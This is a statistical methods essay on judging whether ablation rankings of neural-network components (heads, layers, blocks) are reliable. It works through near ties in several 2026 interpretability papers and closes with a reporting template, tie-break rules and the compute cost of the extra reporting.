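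$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni j} \frac{|T|!\,(k-|T|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[e(T\cup\{j\}) - e(T)\big].$$

The bracket is the extra damage from removing *j* after the components in *T*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before *j*. Head A adds 2.5 in the half of the orders where B has already been removed and nothing in the other half, so its value is 1.25. B's value is also 1.25 and C's is 0.5, so the three values add up to the full effect of 3.0.

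An exact calculation needs the effect of every possible set, which means 4,096 sets for 12 layers and about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads. Researchers therefore usually sample a limited number of orders, which adds its own noise. With 100 random orders, the estimated values of A and B would typically differ by 0.25, although the heads are exactly tied. Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the same kind of average to the parts of a neural network.

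Shapley values also depend on how many components can perform the same function. If five heads, rather than two, could each supply the 2.5, each would have a value of 0.5 and tie with C, even though their shared function would still contribute five times as much as C. A Shapley ranking also averages over states in which most of the components are missing, and these may be very different from the intact model the researcher wants to explain.

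## Published near ties, worked through

Few published rankings include the paired differences needed to test first place, but readers can often tell from the published figures whether it is in doubt. The leading effects are close in four of the following five studies from 2026, and the fifth has a clear leader.

| Model | Components ranked | Data | Largest effect | Second-largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
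| Jet tagger | 16 attention heads | 5,000 jets, five training runs | 1.491 | 1.469 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 heads in one layer | 30 robot episodes | 60.0 points | 56.7 points (two heads) |
| T5-base | 12 decoder layers | 50 summaries | 0.96 points | 0.64 points |
| Pythia-1B | 16 attention blocks | 400 prompts | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-2 small | 24 attention and MLP blocks | 500 pairs of prompts | 3 to 4 times the next | |

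### Two heads level over five training runs

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* ranks heads by the effect of zeroing each one, averaged over five trained copies and 5,000 jets produced by top quarks. Head L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) ranks first at 1.491 ± 0.051, and L1H3 ranks second at 1.469 ± 0.054.

If ± is the standard deviation over the copies, as the paper states, the two averages have standard errors of about 0.023 and 0.024. Without paired differences, we have to treat the heads as independent, so the gap of 0.022 has a standard error of 0.033. The gap is 0.66 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.055 to 0.099.

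Comparing the two heads within each copy could change this result, because the researchers measured both heads in the same five copies. For the lead to be significant, the gap would need a standard deviation below 0.018 across copies, which requires a correlation of at least 0.94 between the two heads' effects.

The researchers call the ranking consistent across all five copies, but only the set of top six heads stayed the same, and their order varied. The paper does not report which places changed. However, its table of joint ablations lists the sum of the separate effects for every pair of the top six heads, apparently in a single copy. These sums imply an effect of 1.512 for L0H1, 1.499 for L1H3, 0.738 for L1H0 and 0.732 for L0H2. The top two are only about 0.01 apart in this copy, and L1H0 is slightly above L0H2, although the paper lists those two in the opposite order for the five copies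 together.

L0H1 and L1H3 each have about twice the effect of the third-ranked head, so they are the only serious candidates for first place.

Head numbers are normally arbitrary, so it is surprising that the same six heads rank highest in all five copies. Two are in layer 0, three in layer 1 and one in layer 3. With four heads per layer, there are 96 ways to fill those places. If each copy filled them at random, all five would agree about once in 85 million studies. The copies may have shared their starting weights, or something else in the training may favour particular head numbers. If they shared starting weights, the agreement would not support the researchers' conclusion that the result is independent of those weights, and the reported spread could be much smaller than the spread over fully independent runs.

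The joint ablations of heads in the same layer also look wrong. Ablating L0H1 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.512, but ablating it together with L0H2 lowers it by only 0.732, which is the effect of L0H2 alone. In the other three same-layer pairs, the joint effect also matches the effect of one head alone to within 0.001. The researchers interpret this as redundancy, but more likely their code ablated only one head of each pair. The top two heads, L0H1 and L1H3, are in different layers, so this problem may not affect their joint result. Ablating both lowers the logit difference by 2.570, less than the 3.011 sum of their separate effects, so their effects overlap. This makes sense if L1H3 uses L0H1's output.

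Path patching, a version of activation patching that traces effects along particular routes, does separate the leading heads. The researchers replaced each jet's particles with those of another jet, then restored one head's original output. To score the head, they divided the resulting change by the difference between the original and corrupted runs. L0H1 scored +4.25 and L1H3 scored −2.48, so they push the output in opposite directions. The researchers call L0H1 a source of information and L1H3 a relay that needs L0H1's signal.

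This result describes what each head does, but it does not show which one causes more damage when zeroed. It also comes from one copy of the model and 2,000 jets. The scores look large because the researchers divided by only −0.068, the difference between mean logit differences of 0.021 and 0.089. Restoring one head changes the model's mean logit difference by about −0.29, and restoring the other changes it by about +0.17. The opposite signs are more informative than the sizes, because dividing by a number so close to zero makes the sizes unstable. A second way of corrupting the jets gave the same signs, with scores of +3.78 and −2.17.

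### One episode between ranks

Some rankings are based on scores that can take only a few values. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested whether Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model from Google, could help control a simulated robot. Bektursun took one layer of the model, left its weights unchanged, and trained only small networks around it. The agent completed a task with cubes in 63.3% of 30 episodes.

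Head 28 of layer 26 (L26.28) was of special interest because it strongly attends to matching words in English text and also matters when the model copies strings of bits. Zeroing it reduced success by 53.3 points, the fourth-largest drop among the layer's 32 heads.

| Head zeroed | Drop in points | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 19 |
| L26.18 | 60.0 | 1 |
| L26.0 | 56.7 | 2 |
| L26.25 | 56.7 | 2 |
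| L26.28 | 53.3 | 3 |
| L26.5 (comparison head) | 16.7 | 14 |

The percentages look more precise than they are. Each episode counts for 3.3 percentage points, so one more success would put L26.28 in a three-way tie for second place, and two more would tie it for first.

Bektursun used the same starting conditions for every head, which allows a paired test. The test counts only episodes that succeed with one head zeroed and fail with the other. Even in the case most favourable to L26.18, where there are two such episodes and both fail only when L26.18 is zeroed, the two-sided p-value is 0.5. A lead must be at least six episodes to be significant, so the data cannot separate L26.18 from any head whose removal leaves six successes or fewer.

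Even if the measured success rates were exactly right, ablating L26.28 would reduce success at least as much as ablating L26.18 in about 21% of new sets of 30 independent episodes. Separating the first-ranked head from the fourth with 80% power would take roughly 220 episodes, and separating it from the two heads tied for second would take roughly 670.

A finer measure may be a better remedy than more episodes. The agent succeeded only 19 times before ablation, and each of the top four ablations removed at least 16 of those successes. Heads that differ in importance can look alike when removing any of them almost destroys the behaviour. Measuring how close each cube came to its target, for example, might separate them with fewer episodes.

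The comparison with L26.5 is much clearer. Bektursun chose this head because it scores low on the text-copying measure, and zeroing it left 14 successes, 11 more than zeroing L26.28 did. The p-value is between 0.001 and 0.013, depending on which of the 30 episodes succeeded under each ablation. But L26.5 ranks 23rd of 32, so this result only places L26.28 above a head from the lower part of the ranking.

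Bektursun then repeated this comparison in five agents trained with different seeds. The Gemma weights were the same in all of them, so L26.28 was the same head each time. Zeroing it did more damage than zeroing L26.5 in all five agents, by an average factor of 1.82. A one-sided paired t-test gives p = 0.039, or 0.078 two-sided. A one-sided test is defensible because Bektursun had predicted the direction, though the original agent is one of the five and has the largest ratio, 3.20, while the other four average about 1.5.

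The replication did not include L26.18, L26.0 or L26.25, so it provides no evidence about which head ranks first. Bektursun places L26.28 in the top tenth and does not claim that it is the most important head. L26.28 ranks fourth of 32, which is the top eighth. The data support a looser claim, that L26.28 belongs to a group of heads whose removal nearly stops the agent from succeeding.

Another control weakens the case that this head is special. Bektursun compared L26.28 with the three heads whose output weights were closest to its own in overall size. The average drop from ablating those heads was 45.6 points, not far below the 53.3 for L26.28. Ablating two of them, L26.18 and L26.25, did more damage than ablating L26.28.

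### Layer effects that resemble noise

In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) ablated the 12 decoder layers of T5-base, a model that reads a text and generates a new one. They scored 50 summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. The intact model scored 24.94.

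| Layer ablated | Change in ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| 12 | −0.96 |
| 2 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −0.45 |
| 7 | +0.57 |
| 5 | +0.59 |
| 11 | +0.88 |

The researchers call layer 12 the single most critical layer. They give no standard errors, intervals or tests for these changes, although they test other comparisons in the paper. The table covers only selected layers, so an omitted layer could rank between layers 12 and 2.

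Layer 12 leads layer 2 by 0.32 points, or 16 points in total over 50 summaries. A 16-point change in a single summary could account for the whole lead. For the lead to be significant, the paired differences between the two layers would need a standard deviation below about 1.1 points. Such a small spread seems unlikely for a score that depends on exact wording, since an ablation that changes one word early in a summary can also change everything after it.

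The positive changes suggest how large the noise may be. Ablating layer 11 improved the score by 0.88, almost as much as the 0.96 drop from ablating layer 12. Suppose no ablation had any true effect, and each measured change had an independent error with a standard error of 0.57. The lowest and highest of 12 changes would then average about −0.93 and +0.93, very close to the reported values. At least one layer would show a drop of 0.96 or more in about 43% of such studies.

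A standard error of 0.57 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 points per summary. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the changes in individual summaries. Some of the effects may be real, since removing a layer can help if that layer interferes with the task. The published averages are not enough to distinguish such effects from noise.

The researchers also ablated the first few layers together, and two of these results are hard to reconcile with the table. Ablating layer 2 alone lowered the score by 0.64 points and ablating layer 1 alone lowered it by 0.14, but ablating both lowered it by only 0.07. Either removing layer 1 reverses most of the loss from removing layer 2, or errors of about half a point are common in this experiment.

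Ablating layers 1, 2 and 3 together lowered the score by 4.47 points, 3.6 times the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the early layers can partly replace one another. This drop would be significant even if the change in each summary's score had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the study's strongest evidence is about these three layers rather than layer 12.

Onyshchuk and colleagues argue that the ablations agree with a separate measurement of how narrowly each layer focuses its attention on the source text. Layer 3 has the highest median focus over 100 articles, at 0.1612, and they treat it as a distinctive peak. But layer 9 is close behind at 0.1561, and they describe it as part of a redundant group. The gap is small enough that this ranking also needs a paired comparison, article by article. Layer 12, the supposed leader in the ablations, has the second-lowest focus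 of all, so the two measurements agree only in the loose sense that layers 3 and 12 are unusual in both.

The researchers would need about 1,230 summaries to have 80% power to confirm layer 12's lead over layer 2, if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 4 points.

### A group measured better than its members

Pythia-1B can label short descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after seeing eight labelled examples. If all eight have the label "cat", it answers "cat" even when the description fits a dog. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used activation patching to find the layers responsible. For each test item, Liu saved the output of an attention block from a run with balanced labels and inserted it into the run with eight "cat" labels. The recovery is

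$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{cat labels}}}{P_{\text{balanced}}-P_{\text{cat labels}}},$$

where each *P* is the probability of "dog". Layer 7 recovered 47.8%, layer 11 recovered 42.4% and layer 10 recovered 25.9%. None of the other 13 layers reached 11%.

Liu gives no intervals for the single layers. The average probability of "dog" is 0.048 with the "cat" labels and 0.443 with balanced ones, a difference of 0.395, so layer 7's lead of 5.4 points amounts to about 0.02 in probability.

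Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 together recovered 98.4%, with a 95% interval from 84.2% to 111.7%, which implies a standard error of about 7 points. If the standard errors of the single layers are proportional to their recoveries, they are about 3.4 points for layer 7 and 3.0 for layer 11. The gap between these two layers is then 1.2 standard errors if their errors are independent, and it is significant only if the correlation between the errors exceeds 0.64. If each layer's standard error is instead as large as the group's, the correlation has to exceed 0.92.

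The 400 prompts are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from 20 seeds that each put the same eight examples in a different order. Liu accounts for this by resampling whole seeds, but the interval still covers only new orders of these examples. New examples could change the recoveries by more than the interval indicates.

Patching a group avoids having to choose a first-ranked layer, and Liu's evidence for the group is much stronger. Recovery averaged 18.0% across all 560 possible sets of three layers. Layers 7, 10 and 11 came second with 113.5%, behind layers 7, 8 and 11 with 125.4%. A recovery above 100% means the patched model is more confident in "dog" than the model with balanced labels. If the aim is to restore normal behaviour, the second-placed set is better because its recovery is closer to 100%.

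The recovery of one fixed set varied considerably between experiments. Layers 7, 10 and 11 recovered 98.4% in the main experiment and 113.5% in the search over all sets. Liu also measured them on four groups of five seeds and got 95.3%, 95.3%, 104.1% and 116.8%. The highest figure came from the group that shared seeds with the search. The other three average 98.2%, so the search probably overstated this set's recovery, as expected from the winner's curse for a set near the top of a long ranking. Some of this variation may affect layers 7 and 11 equally and cancel in their paired difference, but a lead of 5.4 points is small compared with it.

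Liu describes the group as centred on layer 7, partly because this layer appears in all ten of the best sets. This supports ranking layer 7 above layer 11 only if some of those sets leave out layer 11, and the top two both include it. A direct test would compare sets that differ only in these two layers, such as layers 7 and 10 against layers 11 and 10, on the same prompts.

The ranking also changes when Liu patches single heads instead of whole attention blocks. The highest-ranked head is in layer 10, the third-ranked layer, and recovers 16.7%. The four highest-ranked heads together recover 87.6%, and only one of them is in layer 7. But the model still answers "cat" when the highest-ranked head and a leading head in layer 11 are zeroed. Inserting a head's normal output can thus restore the right answer even when removing that output does not prevent it.

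In Llama-3.2-1B, single layers were an even poorer guide. The best one recovered only 6.7%, so the separate recoveries of the five best could add up to at most 33.5%, but together those five recovered 89.2%.

### A clear lead and its limits

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) ranked the 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on factual recall. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", for example, they replaced the first MLP block's output at the last token with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

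They repeated such swaps on 500 pairs of prompts and gave each block *g* the score

$$S(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y_{\text{swap},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where *Y* is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. The first MLP block ranked first with each of three seeds, and its score was three to four times the runner-up's every time. The researchers also report the same top three blocks in the same order for all three seeds.

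The size of the lead is better evidence than the agreement between seeds. If two blocks were exactly tied, the same one would still lead in all three seeds a quarter of the time. But if one block scores three times as high as another and the errors are independent, the gap is significant even when each score's standard error is as much as 32% of its value. Pairing would probably make the estimate of the gap more precise. In the jet tagger, by comparison, the leader's effect was only 1.5% larger than the runner-up's.

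The score squares each change in the logit difference, which makes the lead look larger than it would on the logit scale. When a score is three to four times as high, the typical change is 1.7 to 2 times as large. Because of the squaring, a block can also score highly by changing answers in either direction, whereas increases and decreases would cancel in an average effect.

All three seeds used the same released GPT-2 small, so the result applies only to that model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading block on the same task was the first attention block instead of the first MLP block.

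Which layer ranks first also depends on the intervention. GPT-2 small's first MLP block ranked only ninth of 24 under zero ablation, and 11th and 13th under two other standard methods. By the squared score, swapping the block's output did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the block passes on information about the prompt, and that wrong information harms the answer more than no information.

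Even with swapping, the lead depends on which prompts supply the replacement outputs. In a further experiment, the researchers used 141 pairs of prompts for each of three kinds of replacement. The two prompts differed only in their subject, only in the relation asked about (such as citizenship or ownership), or in both.

| Replacement prompt | First MLP block | Attention block of layer 9 (runner-up) |
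|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | little changed from 0.067 |

The MLP block leads by a factor of 3.2 when both parts differ and by a factor of 12 when only the relation differs. When only the subject differs, the two scores are close, and we would need the paired differences from those 141 pairs to tell which block is ahead.

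## How to report an ablation ranking

We often had to guess how strongly the leading effects were correlated when we tested the rankings above, because the papers give no interval for the gap between those effects. We know of no audit that counts how many ablation studies report such an interval, error bars, seeds or corrections for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit results seldom come with uncertainty estimates, but they give no figure.

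### What papers report now

The closest audit, *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), looked for a different omission. It checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, for example that patching a component does not activate a dormant backup. None of the ten papers coded had a section on such assumptions. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, and the other seven had no test that could have counted against their claims.

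Two other coders then classified 30 papers from their titles and abstracts. They found no such section either, but an abstract would rarely mention one. They agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how fully the assumptions were disclosed. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so their counts can't be used to estimate how common the omission is.

Many machine-learning papers include a checklist that the authors fill in about their own work. According to the checklist guidance in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), authors should give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for their main claims. For error bars, they should also state what source of variation the bars cover, how they were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

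An ablation study could follow this guidance by reporting separate intervals for layers 7 and 8 without testing their order. The guidance doesn't cover the difference between two results or the bias from picking the largest of many.

Authors can also answer "no" when asked whether they report error bars. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge in language models, gives none because they are "not standard" in its benchmark protocol. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) also gives none, but it reports both the average and the best result over three seeds. The best of three normally distributed results is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean.

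*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. That is more informative, but readers may mistake the mean plus or minus one standard deviation for a confidence interval. With three seeds, a 95% interval for the mean is about 2.5 times as wide.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, sets a minimum standard for reproducible papers. Authors should state the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware and how they tuned their settings, include every ablation the text mentions, and release their code. Complete results matter especially for a ranking. The T5 study in the previous section printed results for only selected layers, so readers cannot be sure which layer came second.

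### Two proposed thresholds

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the circuits found on at least 100 bootstrap resamples have an average pairwise Jaccard index above 0.8. They call this threshold tentative and recommend a caveat for circuits that fall below it. The bootstrap circuits in their study averaged 0.56.

The threshold is strict for sets of components, since two lists of ten must share at least nine to pass. Lists that share nine have an index of 0.82.

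The 0.8 threshold is a poor test of whether the first-place ranking is reliable. Suppose two layers are exactly tied, and a researcher applies the threshold to the top-ranked layer alone. The index for two redraws is 1 if the same layer ranks first in both and 0 otherwise, so the average exceeds 0.8 when one layer ranks first in more than 89% of redraws. This happens in about 23% of such studies, however many prompts they use. A longer list can also pass when the order of its first two layers is unknown, as with layers 7 and 8 in the 12-layer example.

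A hundred redraws are enough to estimate an average index, but too few to estimate precisely how often a layer ranks first. If the true share is 97.5%, the estimate from 100 redraws has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Using 10,000 redraws reduces the standard error to 0.16 points and takes little time if the per-prompt effects are stored.

Xu advises using at least five seeds when a control effect is large or unexpected. Here a seed means a random draw of control heads, not a training run. Five draws give a fair idea of a typical control, because the median of all possible draws lies between the smallest and largest of the five 94% of the time. They are less informative about extreme controls, since a sixth draw falls outside the range of the first five a third of the time. A researcher needs the 19 draws calculated earlier to show at the 5% level that the chosen heads have a larger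 effect than random ones.

### Prompts that share a template

If the prompts come from a few templates, the researcher should calculate a clustered standard error for the gap. Let *D*ᵢ be the paired difference on prompt *i*, and let *c* stand for a template. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within one template. If they tend to have the same sign, they do not cancel, and the standard error grows. If each template has *m* prompts and paired differences from the same template have correlation *r*, the clustered standard error is about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) times the ordinary one.

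Suppose the 200 prompts in the example come from ten templates with 20 prompts each, and *r* = 0.1. The standard error of the gap is then 1.7 times as large. If the effects of layers 7 and 8 have a correlation of 0.95, layer 7's lead falls from 2.24 standard errors to 1.31 and is no longer significant.

With only ten templates, the threshold for significance also rises from 1.96 to about 2.26 standard errors, so a lead of 2.24 standard errors would just miss it even if *r* were zero. Adding more prompts from the same ten templates would help little, so new templates are a better use of computing time.

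Clustering is appropriate when the templates represent a larger population of phrasings. If the claim covers only these ten templates, differences between them are part of the result, and the standard error should include only the variation within each template. The report should state which population the claim covers.

### Tie-break rules

Sometimes a researcher has to pick one layer, for example to run a further experiment on it. Jiang (2026) faced this problem in *Refit the Probe* when using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a variable from a layer's activations. On a nested-bracket task, the probes reached perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture.

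In a four-layer Mamba-type model, the "best" layer was layer 2 for some seeds and layer 3 for others. Ablating the probe's direction at one of these layers removed 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance, while ablating it at the other had no effect. Averaging over seeds would have made this difference look like variation between the trained models, when much of it came from measuring different layers.

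Jiang therefore takes the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within 0.5 points of the maximum. An ablation study could use the same kind of rule, with the indifference margin as the tolerance. In the 12-layer example, with a margin of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5, two researchers who each sampled 200 prompts would name the same layer about 97% of the time with this rule. They would agree about 64% of the time if each named the layer with the largest measured effect.

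This agreement comes from the convention. Even if layer 8 were truly ahead by 0.02, the rule would select layer 7 in about 85% of studies. The researcher should choose the rule before seeing the results and describe layer 7 as the layer selected by the rule, not as the most important one. The selected layer can still vary between samples when a shallower layer trails the top-ranked one by about as much as the tolerance.

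### Leaderboards that change under small choices

Rankings of language models have the same weaknesses as rankings of their components. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they identify the parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. Each model analysed the same prompt several times, and its score was the average Jaccard index between the resulting lists. Sarkar then redrew the prompts 10,000 times and reranked all the models on each usable redraw.

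| Rank | Model | Prompts | Score | Redraws with the same rank | Rank under another merging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | 1 |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | 2 |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | 3 |
| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | 5 |
| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | 6 |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | 4 |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | 7 |
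| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | 8 |

The ranking is reliable for last place but not for first. The leader's score comes from only three prompts, while the runner-up's comes from 22. Bootstrap shares can mislead in a near tie. Sarkar uses them only as a diagnostic and considers rank confidence intervals a better tool.

The last column shows the effect of choosing a different round of experiments, a choice that many papers would not mention. Sarkar had measured some models on the same prompt in more than one round, and the original table used the round with the larger time budget. Using the earliest round instead changed four of the eight scores and three of the ranks without any new runs. It also lowered the share of perfectly repeatable results from 27.6% to 20.5%.

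A first attempt at this comparison replaced only one model's score and suggested that seven of the eight were unaffected. Sarkar therefore recommends running such comparisons in full rather than asserting that the result is robust. The same question arises in an ablation study when a researcher repeats some prompts after a crash or adds a second batch for the leading layers, and the researcher should state which results the ranking uses.

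Four of the eight models became unavailable within ten weeks of the measurements, but Sarkar could still check the results because most of the raw outputs were saved. Per-prompt effects let researchers check an ablation study in the same way. They are useful even when the model remains available, because other researchers can test a different pair of layers without running the model.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few data points someone would have to remove to change a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, removing the most influential 0.003% of votes changed the top-ranked model. Their method uses an approximation to find these votes, then recalculates the ranking without them. For about 50,000 votes, this took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

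The check is even simpler for an ablation ranking based on averages. The researcher sorts the paired differences and removes the largest ones until the lead disappears. If the differences in the example are roughly normal, the researcher must remove about five of the 200 prompts to reverse the order of layers 7 and 8 at a correlation of 0.5, and about 16 at a correlation of 0.95. The check identifies the prompts the lead depends on, which may contain errors or share an unusual feature. It is not a significance test, because nobody would lose exactly those prompts by chance.

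### A reporting template

The following report fills in the 12-layer example, assuming independent prompts and a correlation of 0.5. It uses zero ablation as the main method and includes the result from the fifth section, where mean ablation put layer 8 ahead by 0.03.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Which layer of this trained model lowers the logit difference most, on average, when ablated? |
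| Population of prompts | All sentences from a published generator; 200 independent draws |
| Method and metric | Zero ablation, chosen in advance; average drop in logit difference |
| Effects, with simultaneous 95% intervals | Layer 7: 0.52 (0.439 to 0.601)<br>Layer 8: 0.50 (0.419 to 0.581)<br>Layer 3: 0.41 (0.329 to 0.491)<br>The other nine: listed in full |
| Paired gap, layer 7 minus layer 8 | 0.02 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.075), p = 0.48; standard deviation of the paired differences 0.40 |
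| Indifference margin | 0.05, fixed in advance; practical equality not shown |
| 95% confidence set for the top rank | Layers 7 and 8, by multiple comparisons with the best |
| Robustness checks | Mean ablation: layer 8 ahead by 0.03 (standard error 0.028)<br>Removing about five prompts reverses the order |
| Released data | The metric for the intact model and each of the 12 ablations on every prompt, with the prompts, code, seeds and model version |

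The intervals for the effects are wider than those in the first section because they account for the top layer having been chosen from twelve. The standard deviation of the paired differences takes up little space, and readers can use it to calculate how many prompts a follow-up would need. The released table would have 200 rows and 13 columns, plus a template column if any prompts share a template.

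The researcher should choose the main method, the metric, the margin, and the test or confidence set before looking at the results. Anything added later can be reported as exploratory. If the study compares several training runs, the report should show the gap in each run, since an average can hide changes in the layers' order between runs.

### Wording that the data support

| Wording | Supported by the example? |
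|---|---|
| "Layer 7 had the largest measured effect on these prompts under zero ablation." | Yes, as a description of the sample |
| "Layers 7 and 8 lead, and we cannot tell which has the larger effect." | Yes |
| "Layer 7 is the most important layer." | No; its lead over layer 8 has p = 0.48 |
| "Layers 7 and 8 are equally important." | No; the gap could exceed the margin of 0.05 |
| "Layers 7 and 8 are the two most important layers." | Only if the researcher planned a test of the top two |
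| "There is a 76% chance that layer 7 is the most important." | No; 76% is its share of bootstrap redraws |
| "Layer 7 matters most in 12-layer models." | No; the study covers one trained model |

If the runner-up test was the planned analysis and the correlation is 0.95, the researcher could write that layer 7 has a larger effect than layer 8 under zero ablation, but that the difference is smaller than the margin. Every supported claim should name the ablation method unless it holds under several methods.

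*Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of weighting the training loss in a language model and calls its main version the strongest on all four summary scores. This is true, but it can sound like a stronger claim than it is, because the main version leads a slightly altered one by only 0.08 to 0.16 points. Its lead over standard training is 2 to 6.5 points.

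Zhu and colleagues also say that the altered version "nearly matches" the main one and that the order was stable under a paired bootstrap. An interval for the small gap would be clearer than the word "stable", especially since resampling the test data does not account for differences between training runs. The evidence for weighting the loss in this general way is much stronger than the evidence for choosing one version over the other.

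Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, removed parts of a system that turns instructions and photographs into plans, and ran 36 paired comparisons on 39 examples. Retrieving similar examples for the model had a large, significant benefit. The smaller additions usually helped, but the researchers could not distinguish their effects from noise, and concluded that fine-grained rankings of the parts were not robust.

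They also note that none of the 39 examples contained an ambiguous instruction, so the comparison could not test the intended benefit of the part that resolves ambiguity. A low rank for that part would be weak evidence of its value either way. This is why the template begins with the question and the population of prompts.

### What the extra reporting costs

Most of the template requires no further runs of the model.

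| Step in the 12-layer example | Additional ablated runs |
|---|---|
| Rank 12 layers on 200 prompts | 2,400 |
| Calculate intervals, the paired gap, the confidence set and bootstrap redraws | 0 |
| Repeat the ranking with mean ablation | 2,400 |
| Ablate layers 7 and 8 together | 200 |
| Compare layers 7 and 8 on 2,470 new prompts | 4,940 |

The last step has 80% power if the true gap is 0.02 and the correlation is 0.5. It takes twice as much compute as the original ranking, and reporting both layers as leaders takes no extra compute, so the step is worthwhile only if the order of the two layers matters.

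Exact measurement is less practical for smaller components such as edges, because there are many more of them. By Méloux and colleagues' formula, measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two runs per edge per prompt, or about 13 million runs for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 200 prompts. A researcher can instead screen the edges with gradient estimates, then measure the top-ranked ones exactly on new prompts. The report should describe the result as a ranking of only the edges that passed the screen, because the screen may have missed an important one.

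An exploratory ranking can use far fewer prompts if its only purpose is to choose components for further study. With 50 prompts, the 12-layer ranking takes 600 ablated runs. At a correlation of 0.5, a 95% confidence set includes every layer whose measured effect is within about 0.14 of the largest. With the measured effects in the example, the set would contain only layers 7, 8 and 3. The researcher can study all three, or pick one with a tie-break rule, without claiming that any ranks first. In the report, they need to include only the number of prompts, the method and metric, all the measured effects with their standard errors, and a statement that the order is untested.

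A clear lead also needs less statistical analysis. If one layer is ten standard errors ahead of every other, the paired gap and its interval are enough to establish that it ranks first for that method and population. Time is better spent testing another ablation method or a new set of templates than refining the confidence level, since either test could change the ranking.
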